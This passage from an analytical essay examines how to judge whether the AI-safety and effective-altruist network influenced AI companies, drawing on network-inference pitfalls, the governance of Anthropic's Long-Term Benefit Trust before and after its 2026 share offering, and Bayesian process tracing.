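If the first organisation has not adopted it, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Mistaking these for the two probabilities in Dahl's measure of power would give an influence of 0.36, but the true figure is zero because the organisations in this example never speak to each other.

Researchers usually respond by adjusting for whatever they can measure. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among the users of an instant messenger. It compared users who had friends on the service with users who had none, matching them on 46 characteristics. This accounts for those characteristics but not for any other trait that affects both friendship and adoption. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that adjusting for every source of homophily is generally impossible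 unless researchers control how the data are collected and can obtain extremely rich data. For AI companies, the trait that matters most is how worried the founders and senior staff are and how they would act on that worry, which no grants database records.

The direction of a tie is also weak evidence of influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might seem to work equally both ways. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found that prediction worked better in one direction. This can happen when the people whom others name as friends differ systematically from the people who name them. So it would prove little if companies cited METR more often than METR cited companies.

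A map of ties can't establish selection on shared beliefs either. In another simulation, people's choices initially had nothing to do with their social type. People then copied their neighbours, who tended to be of the same type, and before long type predicted choice. During the run, one type switched from favouring one choice to favouring the other. Similarly, if AI companies with worried founders mix mostly with one another and copy each other's safety policies, it will look as though the founders' worries produced the policies.

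Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found a similar obstacle in the study of groups, which he called the reflection problem. He later explained the name using the example of a person and their image in a mirror, which move together. Unless you know something about optics, you cannot tell from the movements, however long you watch, whether the image causes the person's movements, reflects them, or responds with the person to something else.

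A simplified version of Manski's model shows the difficulty. Take a group of companies whose founders are all equally worried, and let c stand for how worried they are. Each company's chance of adopting a policy is

y = βm + γc

where m is the share of the group that has adopted it, β is the strength of the group's influence on each member, and γ is the direct effect of worry. In equilibrium the share that adopts equals each company's chance of adopting, so m = γc / (1 − β). Set c at 0.3. If the group has no influence (β = 0) and worry has a strong effect (γ = 2), then 60% of the companies adopt the policy. If the group has a good deal of influence (β = 0.5) and worry has half as much effect (γ = 1), then 60% adopt it too. An observer who sees only the 60% can't tell which world this is.

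Manski also showed that a researcher who does not already know which group people look to can't work it out from their behaviour. This matters here because nobody knows whether a company's leaders care most about the opinion of the AI-risk network, of rival companies or of their own staff. To get around the problem, a researcher needs to find companies within a group that differ in how worried they are, or an outside event that changed one company's ties but not its beliefs. Later studies have used such designs. Better statistics have not removed the problem. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) proposes a way to get the outside variation from the shape of the network itself, but it also starts from the premise that the data can't identify the effect without such variation.

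Manski thought economists and sociologists had disagreed about social influence for decades without converging because behaviour fits both views. Sacks and the effective altruists may be disagreeing for the same reason. But the proofs apply only to data on who is connected to whom and who did what. Manski lists two other kinds of evidence, experiments and people's own statements about why they act as they do. At an AI company, statements are more likely than experiments to provide useful evidence, especially statements made before the tie existed.

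### How often chance puts tied people on a board

Simple arithmetic can test only one of the rival explanations, coincidence, and only if someone has counted the people without ties as well as those with them.

Suppose a company wants seven people for a board that will oversee the safety of its models, and 30% of the qualified candidates have some tie to the network. If the company picks seven of these candidates at random, the chance that none has a tie is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. The chance that exactly one does is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 25%. So the board will have two or more tied members about 67% of the time, even though the company paid no attention to ties.

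This calculation depends on the share of candidates who have ties, here 30%. If only 5% had ties, a random board would have two or more tied members about 4% of the time, so finding two would be surprising. A map that shows only the people with ties can't supply this share, which also depends on how one defines a tie. Suppose each candidate has had ten employers, funders and close colleagues in total, each with an independent 10% chance of some link to the network. If a tie at one remove counts, then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of candidates have one. Adler's link to Anthropic is at more than one remove.

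People who map these ties also tend to look at many companies and write about the most striking, which may have a board with a tied majority only by chance. If 30% of candidates have ties, a randomly chosen seven-person board has a tied majority about 13% of the time. Among five such boards, there is a 49% chance that at least one has a tied majority.

If five of the seven members had ties, coincidence would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that many only 3% of the time. But the network still might not have influenced the appointments, since the company may prefer people who worry about AI. An ordinary number of ties doesn't rule out influence either. If the network's donors paid to train many of the qualified candidates, they may have influenced who was available to join the board, and the calculation would not detect that.

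### When influence runs from the companies to the network

If AI companies influenced the network, rather than the other way round, the map of ties would look the same, and so would the match between the network's recommendations and the companies' actions. A group that depends on the companies might come to recommend policies the companies were already willing to adopt.

AI-risk organisations have a financial reason to avoid harming AI companies if their donors' wealth depends on those companies. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say that they will give away 80% of their equity. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) reports that listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could bring tens of billions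 of dollars to effective-altruist causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two established donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, and asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. A fund with half its assets in those companies would lose 40% of what it has to give. A law that reduced share prices by the same amount would have the same effect, so a charity that relied on such a fund would be putting its own budget at risk by campaigning for the law.

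Evaluators also depend on the companies for permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model may soften its current report without being asked, just as a company may drop a plan because it expects critics to object. The prospect of a job could have a similar effect, since someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it.

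Williams concludes that the movement is too tied to the industry to stop it and "too open to handing the future to AI", so humanists should lead instead. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a stronger claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI companies fill public debate with possible future dangers. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the American cigarette companies, whose heads decided in 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research.

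The worry about AI can't have started with today's AI companies, because MIRI was warning about AI long before the present industry existed. Companies could still have chosen to amplify a worry that suited them, but it is less clear that it does suit them now that it has led to bills in Congress such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

Bak-Coleman expects the network's defenders to reply also that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. Giving shares to charity removes most of the donor's personal stake, but the charity then has the same stake unless it sells. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* contrasts the employees' money with Bankman-Fried's, which came from fraud, and notes that Anthropic's value rests on a real product with real revenue. That should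 reassure charities whose promised FTX grants vanished, but it has no bearing on whether they would criticise Anthropic.

Some people in the network criticise Anthropic fiercely. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the EA Forum, accuses the company of hiding non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and of lobbying to weaken AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. This is evidence that the companies have not silenced the whole network. But a forum post may carry little risk for its author, so a damaging report from an evaluator that relies on Anthropic for access would be better evidence. Funders can also make an evaluator less dependent on the companies. Stan reported that Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood can keep operating on its grant from Coefficient Giving even if OpenAI never invites it back.

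Williams's argument is harder to apply to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Many of them presumably own shares in their companies, which would probably lose value in a slowdown. They may have expected a slowdown to hold back their competitors more, but they are at least as likely to have meant what they signed.

Reverse influence could plausibly have shaped the network's choice of remedies and how bluntly evaluators write, but it seems a weak explanation of why anyone in the network worries about AI in the first place. The case for it rests largely on ties and motives, so it is no stronger than Sacks's case for influence in the other direction. A group may favour working with AI companies because its donors own shares in them, or its donors may have bought the shares because they already believed that careful people should build AI. To tell these explanations apart, one could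 check whether a group's positions changed after its donors acquired the shares, and whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies find it harder to raise money than equally competent groups that do not.

### What maps are good for

A map of ties can help an investigator decide where to look, because a dated tie narrows the search. If a director joined from a funder in March and the company rewrote its policy in June, the investigator can ask for the drafts from April and May. Maps can also rule out claims of influence, since they help to check Dahl's two conditions, a connection and the right order of events. If the director had joined in July, nothing they did on the board could explain the June rewrite.

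A good map for judging influence would show the date and direction of every link, separate money paid from money pledged, and give the maximum number of steps allowed in a tie. It would also include people and organisations without ties, although adding them is tedious and makes the map less striking.

Maps of ties are most useful for exposing conflicts of interest, because a conflict exists whether or not it has affected anyone's judgement. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives without anyone having to prove that they would have ruled unfairly. Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, and that the evaluators were a group called "Cleaner Futures" that depended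 on donations from oil investors. Most people would want to know about the donations before they read the group's reports.

Medical researchers have measured the effect of such conflicts. A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that studies of drugs and devices reach favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer pays for them. The reviewers could detect this because there were many studies, with and without the manufacturer's money, and the papers named their sponsors. AI evaluators have published far fewer reports, so for now the useful step is to list the evaluator's funders, its staff's shareholdings and the terms of its access on the first page of each report.

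## Anthropic's trust and founders who already shared the belief

Anthropic's ties to the AI-risk network are easy to find. Donors to AI-risk causes led its first two large funding rounds, its president is married to a former head of Open Philanthropy, and all five of its first trustees had some link to effective altruism or its money. But these ties don't prove influence, and Anthropic is one of the hardest companies to judge because its founders were worried about AI before the company existed. Selection could therefore explain most of what influence could explain.

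### The founders, their investors and their old colleagues

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the seven co-founders, stated their concern publicly in June 2016, when they published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four other researchers, including Paul Christiano. The paper is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way to do its job. It appeared about five years before Anthropic was founded, but five years after Amodei's phone call with Karnofsky and Tallinn, so it does not show whether his concern came before his contact with the network.

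By 2017 Amodei had close ties to Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant to OpenAI, where he then worked, it disclosed that he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to his sister Daniela. Advisers are supposed to influence the people they advise, so in that role Amodei may have influenced the funder more than it influenced him.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round that Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022, seven months before his exchange collapsed. Amodei later said that the company had kept Bankman-Fried off the board and given him non-voting shares, so he had no formal control. Spark Capital, an ordinary venture capital firm, led a third round of $450 million in May 2023, and by then Anthropic could evidently raise money without the network.

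One early tie did include a vote on Anthropic's board. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy, was a board member until May 2024.

People have kept moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. That November, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and had led a team that investigated whether advanced AI would come soon, advance fast, have large effects and be dangerous. The move might well affect how Claude behaves, but it cannot have affected the decision to create Anthropic's trust, which the company had described publicly two years earlier.

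### Who designed the trust

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company had been working on the idea since it was founded. The documents for its 2021 funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company checked the legal structure for flaws and looked for people to serve.

Anthropic thanks these lawyers for its trust's design: John Morley of Yale, David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors. None is known for work on AI risk. Feldman had earlier proposed what became Facebook's Oversight Board, so at least one adviser brought experience of a similar body from outside the network.

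Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trace the trust to the founders' convictions. The founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that law did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that a company had to succeed commercially to lead on safety. The three lawyers drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, so their account is very reliable on its terms but less reliable on why it was created, since a client's lawyers have little reason to mention any request from an investor.

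The founders had also worked at OpenAI and seen it add a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. That experience could have made them want a firmer commitment, whatever Karnofsky or Tallinn thought.

The network's most plausible contribution to the trust may have been its money. Investors normally want to choose directors themselves, and the 2021 documents promised some of that power to a committee. Tallinn, who had worried about AI for a decade, was probably easier to persuade than an ordinary investor. Even if he never offered any advice about the trust, his money made a difference to it if other investors would have refused the same terms that year. Investors in the 2023 round did accept the trust, but they got a board seat in return, and by then the company was worth much more. Knowing which offers Anthropic received and refused in 2021 would help to settle this.

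### How the trust works

Stockholders in an ordinary corporation elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public's interests against profit. But this legal form gives the public no way to hold the directors to account, so Anthropic created a trust, which it called a different kind of stockholder.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Under the 2023 terms, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would elect a majority within four years in any event. It also receives advance notice of certain major actions.

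Five trustees run the trust. They own no shares in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the sitting trustees choose their successors. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

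A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees and the stockholders can also change it together, and until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the EA Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Neither the company nor its lawyers had said how large the stockholders' majority had to be, and a low threshold would have made the trust little more than advisory. Anthropic defended the trust as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and said that few people get such a thing right the first time. The threshold would also rise as the trust gained power.

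### What the 2026 share offering changed

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post of 7 October, described the board as it stood just before the offering. Of its seven seats, common stockholders elected two (Dario and Daniela Amodei) and investors with preferred shares elected one (Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital). The trust elected the other four. Three of those directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The fourth seat was empty.

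According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust's directors hold a majority of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the number at four out of seven, based on the final prospectus. The offering changed who elects the other three. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a new share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, enough to fill those seats however other stockholders vote. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

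The trust's majority is less secure than its four seats suggest. According to TechCrunch's account of the filing, relayed by 凤凰网, one of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the choice to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported. The founders can fill three seats and the trust can freely fill three, so the designated seat determines which of them has a majority. This is probably why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

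*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had limited the power of shareholders but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", such as employees paid in shares and technology companies that both invest and supply computing power. At Anthropic, most of the people who may vote on the designated seat have savings that depend on the share price. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, but both also supply the company with computing power. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

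*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' extra share of the votes will lapse once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may matter more after the founders have gone than it does now.

Outsiders can also read more documents than before. loops had complained that the trust agreement was secret, and on 22 October Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal, still called the trust opaque. Four days later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), the filing included the trust and founder agreements among its exhibits. That answers much of the objection about secrecy, but the 33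 exhibits Rijo lists do not include minutes of the trustees' meetings or shortlists of candidates, the records that would help most with attribution.

### The trustees and their ties

Nine people have served as trustees.

| Trustee | Time on the trust | Position when appointed | Known tie to the network when appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | Had founded a research centre at Georgetown with Open Philanthropy's money |
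| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Worked in the network; had advised Open Philanthropy |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023; gone by July 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective-altruist charity | Had worked at Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023; gone by July 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Indirect: GiveWell had recommended the charity's work |
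| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Indirect: had been a managing director of GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Indirect: Open Philanthropy had funded the centre |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | In office by July 2026; left in August 2026 | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | None known |
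| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physicist at Harvard | None known |

The indirect ties deserve little weight because such ties are so common and GiveWell works on global health. Three of the first five trustees had a direct tie, and none of the four later trustees did.

Three of the five people chosen had a direct tie to the network, which is too many to explain by random selection. If 5% of suitable candidates had such a tie, a random choice of five would include three or more of them only about once in 860 tries. But the board wanted people with a deep understanding of AI's risks, and in 2022 and 2023 many of the people who had spent years on that subject worked in the network or received its funding. A board that had never heard of effective altruism might have drawn up a similar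 list. However, Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board, so we can't assume that the network had no influence on the search.

### Two readings of Bernanke's appointment

The trust once included an alignment researcher and a former Open Philanthropy employee. By October 2026 its members included a central banker and an astrophysicist. The network's influence may have declined, or the network may no longer need seats on the trust because the founders already carry out its aims.

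The trust's choice of directors counts against the first reading. In May 2024, when the remaining trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, the trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran a data software company. At the same time, Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was leaving the board. The trust appointed Hastings a year later. The early trustees therefore don't seem to have used their power to put the network's people on the board, and Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If the network never had much influence through the trust, it lost little influence when its people left.

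Anthropic's hiring gives the second reading some support. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both joined in 2025, the year Fontaine became a trustee. A company that had turned away from the network would be unlikely to ask someone from Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of its main product. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also measures the company against goals that most of the network would endorse, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law.

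Other evidence counts against the second reading. Mowshowitz found that the filing plays down the danger from AI, that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI. The filing may play down the danger because lawyers limit what a company can tell investors. The plan is stronger evidence, because many people in the network regard self-improving AI as the main danger. The founders carry out some of the network's aims and reject others, as we would expect when people in the network disagree about its aims.

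A more ordinary explanation seems better than either. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's work on policy, and Christiano left for a post in the US government. Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and Bernanke's appointment followed in July. Anthropic (2026) said he was chosen for his knowledge of how economies respond to disruption. A company about to sell shares to the public has an obvious use for a famous economist, and ties to effective altruism had become a political liability by then. The company's needs would explain the appointment whether the network's influence was rising, falling or negligible.

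This explanation assumes that the company's needs affect the trustees' choices, although the trustees have the final say. There is some reason to think they do. Anthropic said when Cuéllar joined that the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic". In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no shares at stake, as the company often stresses, but the prospect of a job could sway them as it could an evaluator. The appointment doesn't show that Cuéllar was lenient with anyone, but a cooling-off period between leaving the trust and joining the company would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

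### When the beliefs and the ties have one origin

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people like Anthropic's founders would have had a 10% chance of creating something like the trust if they had never met anyone from the network, and a 60% chance after years of contact with it. Suppose also that the network's advice in 2021 raised the chance from 60% to 65%. By Dahl's measure, the early contact had an influence of 0.5 and the later advice an influence of 0.05. An investigator could then reach either of two opposite conclusions that seem right, finding that the network hardly mattered by examining only the emails of 2021, or overstating the effect of that year's advice thirteenfold by crediting it with the whole 65%.

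Only the figure for early contact is in doubt. If the founders sought out Karnofsky and Tallinn because they were already worried, they might have had a 50% chance of creating a trust without meeting either man, and the influence of the early contact would fall to 0.1. The founders' letters and notes from before 2011 would help settle this, if any survive. Their recollections would help less, since people are poor judges of where their convictions came from.

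The case for later influence would be stronger if the network had changed the founders' minds about something specific. A shared belief that AI is dangerous makes some kind of safeguard likely, but it doesn't explain why the trust has five trustees, one-year terms or a stockholder override. Those details seem to have come more from the lawyers than from anyone in the network. A 2021 draft with comments from Tallinn or Muehlhauser that were adopted in the next draft would be good evidence of influence on the trust's content.

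On current evidence, the network probably helped shape what some of the founders believed, and its money may have made the trust easier to set up. Little evidence suggests that its advice changed the trust after that. Critics who describe Anthropic as the network's creation and admirers who credit the network with the trust both rely mostly on the years before 2021, for which the evidence is weakest.

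## Weighing the evidence from inside a single decision

Suppose someone found a 2021 draft of Anthropic's trust with Tallinn's comments in the margin. An investigator would have to decide how much the comments proved, and what it would mean if an even older draft already contained the same ideas. Historians have made judgements like this since Thucydides, mostly by instinct. Political scientists have tried to give the practice rules. They call it process tracing, a name Alexander George borrowed from psychology in 1979.

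Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, explain the idea with a row of fifty dominoes that were standing and are now lying down. The first one may have knocked over the rest, or somebody may have bumped the table. It would help to know whether anyone heard a run of clicks and which way the middle dominoes fell, because looking harder at the first and last dominoes will not settle the question.

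### A chain of events and its rivals

In an invented example, an AI company sets up an ethics board after an institute has been urging companies to have one. The investigator first restates the claim "the institute influenced the company" as a chain of events. In March the institute's director sent a memo to the company's head of policy. The head of policy turned it into a proposal, the proposal persuaded the chief executive, and the directors approved it in June. Each link should have left evidence, such as an email with the memo attached, a proposal that repeats the memo's points, a message in which the chief executive changes position, and the minutes of the June meeting.

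The rival explanations need chains too. If staff forced the board on the company, there should be a petition or some resignations before June. If the lawyers wanted the board because they expected a new law, there should be a legal memo. If the chief executive had wanted a board for years, old notes may mention it. Bennett and Checkel recommend working out what every explanation predicts before turning to the evidence, because investigators who favour one explanation tend to consider the others only when it has trouble fitting the evidence.

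The favoured explanation needs to be compared with specific rivals, because the same evidence can be strong against one and weak against another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the example of a suspect's glove found at the scene of a murder. The glove is weak evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. Similarly, friendly emails between the institute and the chief executive are some evidence against the theory that the lawyers wanted the board. They are much weaker evidence against the theory that the chief executive already wanted one, because people who want the same thing often write to each other.

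### Van Evera's four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test for a hypothesis, based on how likely the evidence is to appear if the hypothesis is true and how unlikely it is to appear if the hypothesis is false.

- **Straw in the wind.** The evidence is only a little more likely if the hypothesis is true. For example, the institute's director praises the ethics board on the day of its launch. People also praise boards that they had nothing to do with.
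- **Hoop.** The hypothesis has to pass this test to survive, but passing does not prove much. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. For the ethics board, it is whether anyone at the company had heard from the institute before the decision.
- **Smoking gun.** The evidence is strong if it turns up, but its absence means little. An example is an email in which the chief executive sends the institute's memo to the lawyers and asks them to draft a charter from it. Most persuasion leaves no such email.
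- **Doubly decisive.** The evidence settles the matter either way, as when a bank's camera films the face of every robber. For the ethics board, it would take something like a recording of every conversation in which the company's leaders discussed the idea. Hardly any company has one.

The likelihood ratio measures these differences by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and one below 1 counts against it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

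| Test | Probability if the institute caused the board | Probability if it did not | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Fairfield and Charman would drop the labels because evidence varies by degree, which the labels obscure. They point out that one published example of a smoking gun had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of only 4. They would call evidence decisive at a ratio of about 1,000, and nothing in the table comes near that. The labels are still useful for deciding what to look for, and hoop tests should come first.

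A missing document is stronger evidence if someone has searched for it thoroughly. American forces spent months looking for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and questioned captured officials who would have known about them. Nearly all observers then concluded that there were none, because a large weapons programme would have left documents and equipment. A lawyer who has read every mailbox at a company can reason in this way, but not someone who has read only its blog.

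### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says how to combine the ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those after seeing it. The numbers in this example are invented. The hypothesis is that the company set up its ethics board because of the institute's advice, and the only alternative is that the founders set it up because of beliefs they already held. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 3, which means a 25% chance that the institute was responsible. The investigator then finds three pieces of evidence.

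| Evidence | Probability if the institute's advice caused the board | Probability if the founders' own beliefs did | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from the company and the institute attended the same meetings | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| The board's charter reuses the institute's distinctive wording | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| An internal proposal for a board is older than the first contact | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 to 1 |

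In one line, 1/3 × 1.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 1, so the two explanations end up equally likely.

The meetings barely change the odds because founders who worry about AI would probably go to them anyway. The wording is much better evidence, but its ratio is only 8 because a company that had already decided to have a board might still copy a good text. The old proposal makes the institute's influence less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the proposal may have been forgotten until the institute's memo arrived. An investigator who stopped after reading the charter would have been 80% sure that the institute was responsible.

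To choose such numbers, an investigator assumes each hypothesis in turn and asks how surprising the evidence would then be. This is hard to do precisely, because few people can tell 2% from 10% by feel. If the chance of copied wording under the rival hypothesis were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the final odds would be 5 to 2 in the institute's favour. If it were 0.1, they would be 2 to 1 against. Fairfield and Charman admit that numbers can give a vague judgement "false precision", and that small changes may reverse the conclusion when the evidence is mixed, as it is here.

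They think the numbers are more useful for finding out where two people disagree. A critic of the institute and a spokesman for the company might accept every figure in the table except the 0.05. The two could then check how many companies that had no contact with the institute have used its wording. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a further defence, from the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, that researchers had to make these judgements anyway and the method makes them visible.

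Fairfield and Charman also applied the method to a real decision. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich, and the right-wing opposition, which had always protected it, gave way. Fairfield had argued that the president shamed the opposition into this during an election campaign about inequality. Two rival explanations were that Chile's stable party system encourages consensus, and that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose from abolition than before. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolition several times before but dropped it each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman gave this testimony a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 against the party-system explanation, nearly ruling it out, because the same party system had produced no consensus on the earlier occasions. The ratio against the explanation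 about wealthy supporters was only about 2, so the testimony barely weakens it.

The full analysis of this one case was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Few investigators will analyse every claim about an AI company in this much detail, but it is worth doing for the two or three documents that a conclusion depends on.

### Counting the same evidence twice

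Multiplying the ratios works only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. Suppose people from the company and the institute attended ten of the same meetings, and the investigator gives each meeting a ratio of 1.5. Together they come to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise the chance that the institute was responsible from 25% to 95% without any evidence from documents. But if all ten meetings were part of one annual conference, the nine after the first add almost nothing, because anyone who goes once is likely to go again, whichever hypothesis is true. A map with dozens of ties can look like stronger evidence than it is for the same reason.

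Documents also repeat each other. If the company's press release quotes the charter, it will contain the institute's wording regardless of how the board came about. Given the charter, the press release has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Someone who counts it as a second piece of evidence with a ratio of 8 will get final odds of 8 to 1 instead of 1 to 1.

Even different kinds of source may not be independent. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The informant may have read it there, in which case the two sources are not independent. In the Chilean case, the former president and a finance ministry official gave similar accounts of why the opposition yielded. Fairfield and Charman counted these accounts as one piece of evidence, because the two had probably discussed the matter at length.

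### Which sources to trust, and who gains

Much of the evidence about a decision consists of what people said about it. Fairfield and Charman advise investigators to treat the fact that a particular person made a particular statement as the evidence, and to ask how likely that person would be to make it under each hypothesis. If the chief executive says in an interview that the institute's memo was decisive, the statement is strong evidence only if the chief executive would have been unlikely to say so had the memo not been decisive.

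As a rough guide, the sources rank as follows, from most to least reliable.

1. **Drafts and emails from the time.** Their authors did not know how things would turn out, and usually were not writing for outsiders. Some emails are written for the record, however, and whoever releases a batch may leave out the awkward ones.
2. **Sworn testimony.** Witnesses can be punished for lying, and the other side can question them. But they have usually prepared with lawyers, and they may not mention what nobody asks about.
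3. **Interviews.** The interviewer can press for details and dates. People misremember, though, and those who agree to talk may have a stake in one version of events.
4. **Memoirs.** These have the faults of interviews without the follow-up questions, and an author who needs a good story may connect events that had little to do with each other.
5. **Claims of credit.** A group can wait to see what happens and then announce that it wanted this all along.

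The order can change with the circumstances. A private diary may be better evidence than testimony, and an interview in which someone admits something embarrassing may be better evidence than a carefully worded email. Bennett and Checkel note that people are more convincing when they speak against their own interests, as the investor Warren Buffett does when he says rich Americans should pay more tax.

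Those interests can lead people to overstate or understate influence. Dür (2008) explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that lobby groups exaggerate their influence to impress their members, but may also play it down so that nobody organises against them. Officials like to say that they decided freely. In European trade policy, campaigning organisations and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had all the influence.

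Organisations in the AI-risk network face the same temptations. A group raising money has a reason to tell donors that it got a company to adopt a safety framework, so a group that tells them it failed to persuade a company is probably telling the truth. In 2023 a company could look responsible by thanking such a group, but by the autumn of 2026, with the Pentagon posting slogans against effective altruism, both had a reason to keep quiet about the group's influence. A company that credited the network that autumn would therefore be more believable than one that did so in 2023.

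An investigator can also guard against their own bias by predicting what closed records will contain before anyone opens them. Checkel did this in a study of how officials in international organisations come to adopt new norms, and classified minutes that came out later confirmed the predictions. Anyone with a theory about an AI company could do the same before the next lawsuit makes the company's emails public.

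### Other ways of measuring influence

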